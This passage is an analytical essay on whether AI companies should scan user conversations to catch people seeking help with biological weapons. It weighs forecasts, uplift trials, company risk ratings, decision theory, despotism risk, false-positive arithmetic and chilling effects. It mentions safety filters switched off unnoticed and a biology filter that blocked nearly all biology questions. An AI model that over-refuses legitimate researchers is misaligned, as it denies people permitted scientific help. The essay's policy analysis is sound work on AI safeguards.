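The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey on the question. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

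The experts also considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the results, gives their median estimate of the risk in that scenario as 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their best models proprietary and hard to jailbreak, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

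The survey's safeguards did not include reading conversations, which could at most remove some of the risk that those safeguards leave. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline from the 0.4% gives 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 a year, as a crude estimate of the extra risk from AI once the safeguards are in place. If one in ten of these extra epidemics killed 10 million people, and reading stopped one in ten of the attacks behind them, it would lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000. That is the break-even figure if each user's privacy is valued at $1, so a fairly small change to either guess would determine whether reading is justified.

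OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025, which most of the participants hadn't expected until after 2030. They had forecast that the yearly risk would be about 1.5% if this happened. Yet some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was still 0.3%. The panels were different, but forecasters don't seem to think a model's test score translates directly into danger.

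They also disagreed, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so some of the 0.3% is risk that reading chats would hardly ever prevent.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research group GovAI, uses historical cases and expert estimates to model the risk from lone attackers only. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of all science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If they are right, reading conversations would need to stop only about one in a hundred of the additional attacks to save the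 100 lives a year that the main example requires. But the result depends on AI actually giving graduates that skill, and the best evidence on this comes from a laboratory.

### What happened when novices tried

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

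Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show how to handle cells.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't make novices several times as capable at lab work, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect.

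The trial also can't show how much a current model would help an attacker, because models have improved a great deal since. The participants had hardly any hands-on laboratory experience, although half came from biological fields. A disgruntled microbiologist would have plenty and would be better at telling which answers to trust. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes another trial in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on tasks they did entirely at a computer. AI seems to help much more with planning than with handling cells, so the danger depends partly on how long the handling remains difficult.

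Parry and colleagues went back to 65 of their forecasters with the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of people without it did, their median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory skill only about doubled their original estimate, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, supplies and luck.

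### How the companies rate their newest models

AI companies test what a model could do for an attacker if its safeguards failed. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic has placed each of its recent top models between the two. In June 2026 it called its placement of Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers may include governments. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably keep active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The GovAI figures for lone attackers leave out these programmes.

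In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave people 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that their reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence for the previous version, found that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

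OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, as High but not Critical for biology, the same rating it gave the previous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought this was probably right but wasn't sure. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), independent testers found that a version without its biology classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. The testers saw no sudden jump over earlier models.

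These ratings measure ability with the safeguards off and are not probabilities. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with strong biology safeguards added. Safeguards can be missing without anyone noticing. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company admitted in August that the filters had been off for one group of users for 11 months.

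The evidence therefore supports a yearly chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20,000 for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and a smaller chance for one that kills 10 million. Reading conversations could plausibly reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, or by only 1 in a million.

### Pascal's mugging

Many people distrust any argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss settles a practical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom retold it two years later as a conversation. A mugger without a gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man will keep his word, which makes the promise worth 100 happy days in expectation. The wallet is worth one happy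 day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

Critics of reading conversations can compare an AI company's safety team to the mugger in Pascal's mugging. They can argue that the team could make the expected-value calculation favour reading, however unlikely the disaster is, by citing extinction and then the loss of a trillion future lives.

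Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. On a fanatical view, any nonzero chance of a prize, however small, is better than a modest certain good if the prize is large enough. Likewise, however unlikely a terrible outcome is, if it is bad enough, it is better to accept a small certain harm than to risk it. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad things can be is a fanatic in this sense.

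It is surprisingly hard to avoid letting a small probability of vast harm decide the matter. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a thousandth, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

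Every theory of choice therefore has one of three unpleasant implications. On a reckless theory, we should take every swap, and so give up a guaranteed good for almost no chance of a huge one. On a timid theory, we should refuse a swap at some point, and so pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same chain can be built with disasters. It seems sensible for a government to switch from guarding against a pandemic that kills 10 million people to guarding against one ten times as deadly if the chance of success is only a thousandth lower. But after enough of these switches, the government is guarding only against something that will almost certainly never happen.

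Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that extra lives count for less and less as the total amount of good in the world grows. The value of saving a life today would then depend on how many good lives there have already been, including in ancient Egypt, so an archaeologist's discovery could change which gamble a charity should take. Wilkinson finds this harder to believe than fanaticism. He may be right about the theory, but a company that acted on it would have no grounds for refusing the next person who claimed that even more was at stake.

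### Is 1 in 100,000 too small to count?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes that people may treat a probability as zero once it falls below some cut-off. He named the rule after the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had suggested something similar. Each person may choose the cut-off, within reason, and Monton put his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. That would let Pascal refuse a mugger whose promise was extravagant enough, but it would not affect the argument for reading conversations. Even with a trillion future lives counted, the break-even reduction was about 1 in 10 billion, far above Monton's cut-off.

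Others have proposed much higher thresholds. The naturalist Buffon thought people could disregard anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, since a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours. The mathematician Émile Borel put the limit for everyday life at 1 in a million, so he would count a 1 in 100,000 chance that Buffon would ignore.

The choice of period matters as much as the choice of cut-off. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 1 in 1,000 a century, or 1 in 36 million a day. Under Borel's rule, someone who decided each morning whether to read conversations that day could ignore the risk every day for a century, but would have to take it seriously if they decided once for the whole century. A defender of cut-offs needs a reason to prefer one period, and for a standing policy the natural choice seems to be its lifetime.

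It also matters whether the cut-off applies to the probability of the outcome or to the amount by which a measure reduces it. Under Monton's rule, people ignore very unlikely outcomes. If the pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, it is not unlikely enough to ignore, and a measure that lowers that chance by a hundredth reduces a risk worth taking seriously. People who ignored every small change in probability would also never vote or give blood.

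Ordinary safety rules often address risks of this size. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of a large early release of radiation below about 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor. Dutch engineers long designed the sea defences of central Holland to withstand a storm that comes once in 10,000 years. Aviation authorities expect manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner has less than about a 1 in a billion chance per hour of flight. These rules show that few people reject a precaution merely because the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000. But the rules mostly cost money and don't intrude on privacy, so they can't show that reading conversations is justified.

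But an engineer can defend such a figure by testing valves and counting past storms. The mugger's victim has nothing to test and picks a probability only after hearing the size of the prize. This lack of evidence seems to explain most people's reaction to the mugging better than the size of the number does. If the mugger had a long public record of paying out once in every 10 quadrillion promises, the offer would still sound strange, but it wouldn't be a trick.

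The chance of an engineered pandemic is closer to the engineer's kind of number. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Scientists have built a live virus from manufactured DNA, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried and failed to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using its model for potentially dangerous biology. Such use is not the same as planning an attack, but it makes the worry less hypothetical. The estimates also change with new evidence, as they did when the novices failed.

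No trial has measured what share of attacks reading conversations would stop. The calculation multiplies that share by the chance of an attack, so a well-supported figure for the chance of an attack isn't enough to make the result well supported. The figures for extinction are even weaker, because the surveys asked about 100,000 deaths and nobody has tested the assumptions needed to get from there to the death of everyone. An argument for reading conversations starts to resemble Pascal's mugging if it depends on those assumptions or on a trillion future lives, but not if it relies on 10 million deaths and a modest loss of privacy.

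### The chance that surveillance ends in despotism

Anyone who counts small chances of vast harm as a reason to read conversations has to count them as a reason against it too. A system able to read a billion people's conversations could help a despot take power or keep it. The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century didn't last partly because leaders died and their successors changed course, and partly because people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. Better technology for control and longer-lived leaders might remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

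Bostrom acknowledged in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also wrote that constant surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority intrude on every part of life.

Suppose reading conversations lowers the yearly chance of the 10-million-death pandemic by 1 in 20,000. That saves 500 expected lives a year. If we value the loss of privacy at $1 for each of a billion users, it is equivalent to 100 lives at the earlier valuation, which leaves a net gain of 400. The table shows how much reading would have to raise the yearly chance of lasting despotism to cancel that gain.

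| How bad lasting despotism would be | Increase in its yearly chance that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| As bad as 10 million deaths | 1 in 25,000 |
| As bad as 1 billion deaths | 1 in 2.5 million |
| As bad as extinction, counting 8 billion deaths | 1 in 20 million |
| As bad as extinction, counting a trillion future lives as well | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Caplan's 5% is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over a thousand years. If reading conversations raised that annual risk by only one hundredth of its value, the increase would be 1 in 2 million a year. For someone who thinks a thousand years of totalitarian world government would be as bad as a billion deaths, that increase is enough to turn the argument for reading conversations into an argument against it.

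Caplan admitted that his figure is a guess, but researchers have collected forecasts of a milder danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Participants who expected the most backsliding pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. A 25% chance by 2040 is about 2% a year. If reading conversations accounted for a thousandth of that risk, it would add a 1 in 50,000 chance each year. If such a change were as bad as 10 million deaths, the added risk would cancel half the net gain in the example. But countries do recover from authoritarian government, so many people would count it as a smaller loss than that.

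Later critics of Bostrom argue that heavy surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. Bostrom's reasoning about numbers also makes the effect less important. If halving the number of would-be destroyers cuts the risk by only 5% or 10%, a slight increase shouldn't add much.

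Ćirković's other proposal bears more directly on chatbots. He suggests that experts could map which lines of research lead towards dangerous technologies, and governments could then act on those instead of watching everybody. His reason is that invention is not like drawing balls blindly from an urn. He compares technology to a car, which baffles its owner but not a good mechanic. He offers the proposal as an addition to Bostrom's policies rather than a refutation. It seems promising for pathogens, because specialists already know a good deal about which experiments and materials are worrying. It works less well once a chatbot has given the same knowledge to people outside the laboratories that a government can easily supervise.

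A monitoring system that appears to work may also lead governments to neglect other precautions. In the 2025 survey, protecting models and screening DNA orders together removed about two-thirds of the risk in the scenario where AI had taught half of non-experts to make influenza. If politicians dropped the screening because they trusted chat monitoring, the world could easily end up less safe.

### How much would a company's scan add?

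Supporters of reading can reply that the despotism in Caplan's chapter has very little to do with a chatbot company looking for pathogen work. Caplan thought the number of independent countries mattered most. If it didn't fall, he put the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1% rather than 5%. That 0.1% is about 1 in a million a year. If reading raised it by a hundredth, the added risk would be 1 in 100 million a year. Counting such a regime as equal to a billion deaths, that is 10 expected deaths a year, against a net gain of 400 lives.

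They can add that the scan gives a despot little he would not otherwise have. The conversations already pass through the company's computers, and a government prepared to ignore the law could order the company to store and search them even if the company had never scanned for pathogens. A successful attack might also raise the chance of despotism more than the scan would. If a pandemic that killed 10 million people had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to lasting world despotism, then lowering the chance of the pandemic by 1 in 20,000 would lower the chance of despotism by 1 in 2 million, which is as large as the increase that reversed the sum.

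The reply is persuasive for a scan that blocks dangerous answers and keeps nothing. It is weaker for systems that store conversations, link them to named people, let staff search them and have a regular channel to the police, because a new government would inherit a working system. Modern scanners are also easy to redirect. A keyword filter for pathogens is not much use for finding dissidents, but a model that checks conversations against a written policy can look for them once someone rewrites the policy.

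Supporters also can't count the largest stakes only when they help their case. If a trillion future lives count in favour of preventing an extinction-level pandemic, they count equally against taking a small chance of permanent despotism, and the last row of the table applies. Raising even Caplan's lower figure by a hundredth is then 25 times the increase needed to cancel the gain from preventing the smaller pandemic. Supporters could answer that reading also prevents extinction, but they would need to show that it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of despotism. Both changes are far too small for any existing survey or trial to detect.

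## Whether reading would catch attackers and what it costs everyone else

Everyone except people who think reading is wrong at any price needs to know how far it lowers the chance of an attack.

### Ten attackers among a billion users

The difficulty starts with the base rate, which is the share of all users who are attackers. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 10 of them are planning an attack with a pathogen. A scan that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about a million innocent people. A flagged user would be a thousand times more likely than the average user to be an attacker, but the chance would still be only 1 in 100,000.

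If a second, independent check of the same quality examines everyone the first one flagged, about 1,000 innocent people and 10 attackers remain for human review.

| Stage | Innocent people | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| After the first check | 1 million | 9.9 on average | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the second check | 1,000 | 9.8 on average | about 1 in 100 |

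Independence is an optimistic assumption. It means that an innocent person who set off the first check is no more likely than anyone else to set off the second. But a vaccine researcher who asks how a virus evades immunity will probably set off both, for the same reason. If the second check cleared only 90% of the innocent people it examined, 100,000 would remain, or 10,000 for each attacker. Two checks are closer to independent if they use different information, such as the words of a message and whether the user works in a laboratory that studies the virus.

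The 99% figure is optimistic too. Real attackers are so rare that a company can't measure what share its scanner catches. The company can pay people to pose as attackers, but they will try only the tricks they can think of.

The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the 0.1% applies to people or to conversations. If the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and a typical user has 200 a year, it will flag about 18% of users at least once in that year. To keep the number of innocent people flagged at a million, it could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 200,000.

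Critics can cite the fact that, even under generous assumptions, 99 out of every 100 people whose chats a reviewer opens are innocent, while supporters can cite the 999,999 users in every million who never have a person read anything they wrote. If each of the 1,000 innocent people loses $10,000 worth of privacy, as in the earlier example, human review costs $10 million a year in privacy. Review would offset that loss if it lowered the yearly chance of the 10-million-death pandemic by 1 in 10 million.

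They disagree less about the arithmetic than about what a flag should lead to. A million mistaken flags would do far more harm if each one led to a police visit than if each one only blocked an answer.

### The older argument about data mining

The same arithmetic applied after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American officials considered searching travel, phone and purchase records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail. They accepted that data mining can catch credit card fraud, because banks can learn from thousands of known frauds a year. But major terrorist attacks happen once every few years and differ from one another, so a program has almost nothing to learn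 from. It would therefore flag huge numbers of innocent people, and checking them would leave investigators less time for real leads.

Jonas and Harper give the example of Hank Asher, who owned a data company. Soon after the September 11 attacks, he wrote a program to look for people who resembled the hijackers, partly by ethnicity and religion. It produced a list of 1,200 names, including five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks.

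Asher could make the list only because he knew what to look for, so it shows very little about finding the next attacker. Any investigator would still have wanted such a list on September 10, because five hijackers in 1,200 is about 66,000 times their share of the whole population.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, replied to Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale said they had imagined a single scan in which every hit had serious consequences, whereas a sensible system would work in stages and collect more information only about people who were still under suspicion. The system wouldn't need a history of successful attacks, Taipale said, because it could look for preparations such as buying weapons or using false identities. Taipale also said that anything that made a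 search better than chance would help investigators use their time well.

Taipale was right about stages, as the two-check example shows. But his evidence came from model systems, and he said researchers still needed to test real ones. His design also found attackers the first scan had missed, by tracing their links to those it had caught. That could work against a group, but a lone attacker who gets help from a chatbot may have no accomplices to trace.

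A later American programme gave a clearer result. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain phone companies, but not their content, and kept the records for five years. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then traced the people its owner had called, the people they had called, and so on for up to three steps. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, studied it with access to classified files.

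The board's chairman presented its findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly they gave extra leads about people the authorities already knew, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board concluded that the government should end the programme, though two of its five members disagreed with some of the analysis.

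This is probably the best evidence that a government can collect a great deal of information about everyone and gain very little from it. It is also a reason not to take officials' word for a programme's value, since the board could reach its verdict only because it saw the secret files. Harper (2007) had told senators that secrecy made it difficult to know which data-mining programmes existed, let alone whether they worked. Outsiders have the same difficulty with AI companies, which choose which successes to publish.

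### What changes when the scanner can read the words

An AI chat may show what a person wants to do, whereas a phone record shows only who talked and for how long. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that a chat is in some ways easier to judge than a web search. He said a search for how to make a bomb is "extremely cryptic", while a conversation contains much more information.

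Reading content also partly answers the objection about missing patterns. The designers of a scanner for pathogen misuse don't need data on past attackers, because biologists can tell them which kinds of help would be dangerous. The scanner can also do some good without identifying anyone, by blocking the AI's answer. The NSA's phone programme had no equivalent, because the agency wasn't providing help that it could withhold.

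Identifying an attacker is still hard, because a scientist might make the same request. Later in 2014 the oversight board took a much more favourable view of another NSA programme, which collected the content of calls and emails. But unlike a chat scan, which begins with everybody, that programme began with chosen foreign targets. The comparison suggests that content is more useful than call records, but not that searching everyone's content works as well as following selected people.

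A company can have evidence of a coming attack in its chat records and fail to act on it in time. Five days before a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in 2025, he asked ChatGPT about explosives and about phones he could activate without giving personal information. According to The Star, an OpenAI investigator looked for his chats only after the police had named him.

Monitoring has caught some biological misuse, including the cases at Anthropic that Leong reported. These cases show that a company can notice worrying work even when specialists are doing it, but not that monitoring has stopped an attack. They also can't show how many people it missed.

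### Where an attacker could go instead

Someone who knows that a company reads chats can switch providers, open a new account after a ban, or use the AI through a business whose conversations the AI company scans but doesn't store. They can also download a publicly released (open-weight) model and run it on their own computer.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates how much this last route might matter. It compares a world with open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons to one where only well-guarded companies offer such help. It estimates that releasing the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% and kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The essay calls these figures quite uncertain because they depend on how many would-be bioterrorists are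 even slightly competent. A reader commenting on the essay doubts that there are many, since terrorists seldom choose the most damaging attack available to them.

If the estimate is right, the risk from models that nobody monitors could be as large as the whole 1 in 1,000 yearly risk in the earlier examples. Reading chats on commercial services would not reduce that risk. The essay suggests that better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. Unlike reading chats, screening works whichever chatbot the attacker used.

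The value of reading conversations therefore depends on the product of several shares. The table gives two illustrative cases, both of which assume a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would succeed if nobody read conversations.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers who use a monitored service | 50% | 5% |
| Share of those whom the system flags | 80% | 50% |
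| Share of flagged attackers whom the company or police stop | 50% | 20% |
| Attacks prevented | 20% | 0.5% |
| Fall in the yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

If privacy is worth $1 a year to each user, reading has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 to break even. It lowers the chance by twenty times that much in the favourable case and by half that much in the unfavourable one. A better scanner would change only the second row. Even a perfect scanner would at most break even in the unfavourable case, because most attackers would be elsewhere and the company would seldom stop the ones it found.

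Supporters of reading can answer that many attackers don't take precautions. Jonas and Harper, who opposed data mining, point out that two of the September 11 hijackers got California driving licences in their real names, and that one was listed in the San Diego phone book. The Las Vegas bomber worried about anonymous phones but asked a chatbot about them, apparently from an account OpenAI could connect to him.

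Careless attackers may also be the least likely to succeed, and catching someone who would have failed in the laboratory saves no lives. But laboratory skill is different from skill at hiding online. A skilled microbiologist may know very little about the latter, and may assume that technical questions look normal coming from a microbiologist.

Reading can also help by forcing attackers to change their plans. Taipale describes how British forces in Northern Ireland set up a roadblock on a main road and then watched the side roads for drivers trying to avoid it. A person who switches between chatbots and keeps opening accounts may attract attention in the same way. Someone who downloads a model and goes offline won't, but he may have to settle for a weaker model. If open-weight models take a year to match the best monitored models, reading delays him by up to a year. That delay would be useful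 if governments used it to improve screening and vaccines.

### What people stop asking

Reading conversations deters attackers only if they know about it, but then other users will know too, and some of them will stop asking legitimate questions.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for this kind of self-censorship among Wikipedia readers after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. He tracked views of 48 articles, all legal to read, on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Views averaged about 2.8 million a month from January 2012 until the disclosures and about 2.2 million a month from then until August 2014, a fall of about a fifth.

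A fall in the average could come from a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted a model of this form:

monthly views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is the sudden change in June 2013 and d is the change in the trend after that. With all the data, c was a loss of 995,000 views, about a third of the previous month's total, and the trend didn't change significantly. But in two of the months, fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. When Penney left that article out, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

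The evidence for a sudden drop is fairly strong, but the evidence for a lasting one depends on how the analyst treats a single article. Penney compared the results with traffic to other articles, but he had no true control group because the news could have reached anyone. His percentages also don't apply directly to AI conversations, because a government agency is more frightening than a chatbot company.

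In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found a similar reaction on Google. They examined 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each one was. After the disclosures, Americans mostly cut back on terms that might get them in trouble with their government. People in other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker gives "anthrax" as an example of the first kind of term and "eating disorder" as an example of the second. The drop in personal searches is more worrying for defenders of a narrow scan, because it suggests that people who hear about surveillance for terrorism may also stop asking about their health.

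*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share a chatbot account and can see one another's conversations. Some decided before writing anything to change their tone or avoid sensitive subjects, and some opened separate free accounts for a few private questions. These people knew their observers, and many users would probably mind a colleague reading their chats more than they would mind a stranger at a company doing so. But the company, unlike a colleague, can report them to the police from a distance, so the study could overstate or understate how much company monitoring would change users' behavior.

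*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, of whom 82% considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated it more sensitive than email but less sensitive than phone calls. They generally objected to companies sharing it, whatever the purpose, particularly without consent. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, so concern about privacy doesn't always stop people from disclosing sensitive information.

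People may confide in chatbots partly because they don't know who might read the conversation. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* reports a 2026 survey in which 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from friends, parents or doctors. Only 25% of respondents knew that the police can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy and has an interest in such results, but they are plausible. If ignorance is why people confide in chatbots, they will censor themselves more as they learn who might read their conversations. A company could limit this self-censorship by saying little about its monitoring, but then it would deter fewer attackers and have a weaker claim to its users' consent.

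The cost could be large even if few people change their behaviour. If 2% of a billion users each avoided asking questions worth $50 a year to them, the loss would be $1 billion, as much as the privacy cost in the main example. Some of the unasked questions would be about symptoms, abuse or suicidal thoughts, and going without an answer to one of those could cost a person far more than $50.

### Biologists under suspicion

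Some users are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Suppose that 5 million of the billion users study or work in biology, and that the scan wrongly flags 10% of them. That is 500,000 people, half of the million innocent people in the first example. Someone in biology would be about 200 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged. The 10% may be low for a cautious company, since Anthropic's first filter for Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions.

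Taipale quotes a remark from Jonas's blog that shows how the suspicion might grow. Jonas suggested using data mining to decide which people with expired American visas the authorities should look at first, and wrote that a virology student from Saudi Arabia might be "more interesting" than a Japanese games programmer. A reviewer with 1,000 files to read will also be tempted to combine someone's field with their nationality.

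American police face a stricter rule, at least on Jonas and Harper's reading of *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In that case an officer stopped men who had repeatedly walked past a shop window, behaviour that fitted the planning of a robbery and didn't fit any common innocent activity. Many questions about dangerous pathogens wouldn't meet that standard, because a vaccine researcher would ask them too.

Suspicion of researchers can reduce safety as well as being unfair. If they avoid the best models for fear of losing an account or being visited by the police, work on vaccines and treatments will slow down. An attacker faces the same scrutiny but has stronger reasons to put up with a worse model.

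### What a company can't see

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* (2026), Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, argues that conversations alone give a company too little evidence to judge someone it suspects. He notes that health professionals find it hard to predict violence even when they know a patient's history and whether the patient has access to weapons. A chatbot company has only "fragments of language", in a medium that people also use to write crime novels, role-play and let off steam.

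Diab thinks a legal duty to report threats would make companies report too much, since they would be blamed if a threat they hadn't reported led to an attack. An expert body could filter the reports before they reached the police, but it would be judging the same fragments of conversation. He would rather have companies work out voluntary standards with the police and mental-health experts.

His own main example, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, can also support the other side. The police knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, but they didn't have the chats. A chat that means little to a company might matter a great deal to someone who has the rest of the file. Jonas and Harper describe investigators combining clues like this. An informant says that a man visited Afghanistan, business records show that he later took scuba lessons, and a captured computer reveals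 a plot to have divers mine cruise ships. Together these facts justify an investigation, even though none of them proves much alone.

However, they favour starting from a suspect and gathering what is known about him. For chatbots, the police would ask a company for a suspect's conversations, usually with a warrant. This avoids nearly all the false positives, but it can't find someone nobody suspects yet.

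In cases of possible biological misuse, a chat may show that someone understands a technique without showing whether they have a laboratory, materials or any wish to hurt people. The police could find out, but it takes time. If each case needed 40 hours, the 1,000 or so people left after two independent checks would occupy about 20 investigators for a year, while the million left after one check would occupy about 20,000.

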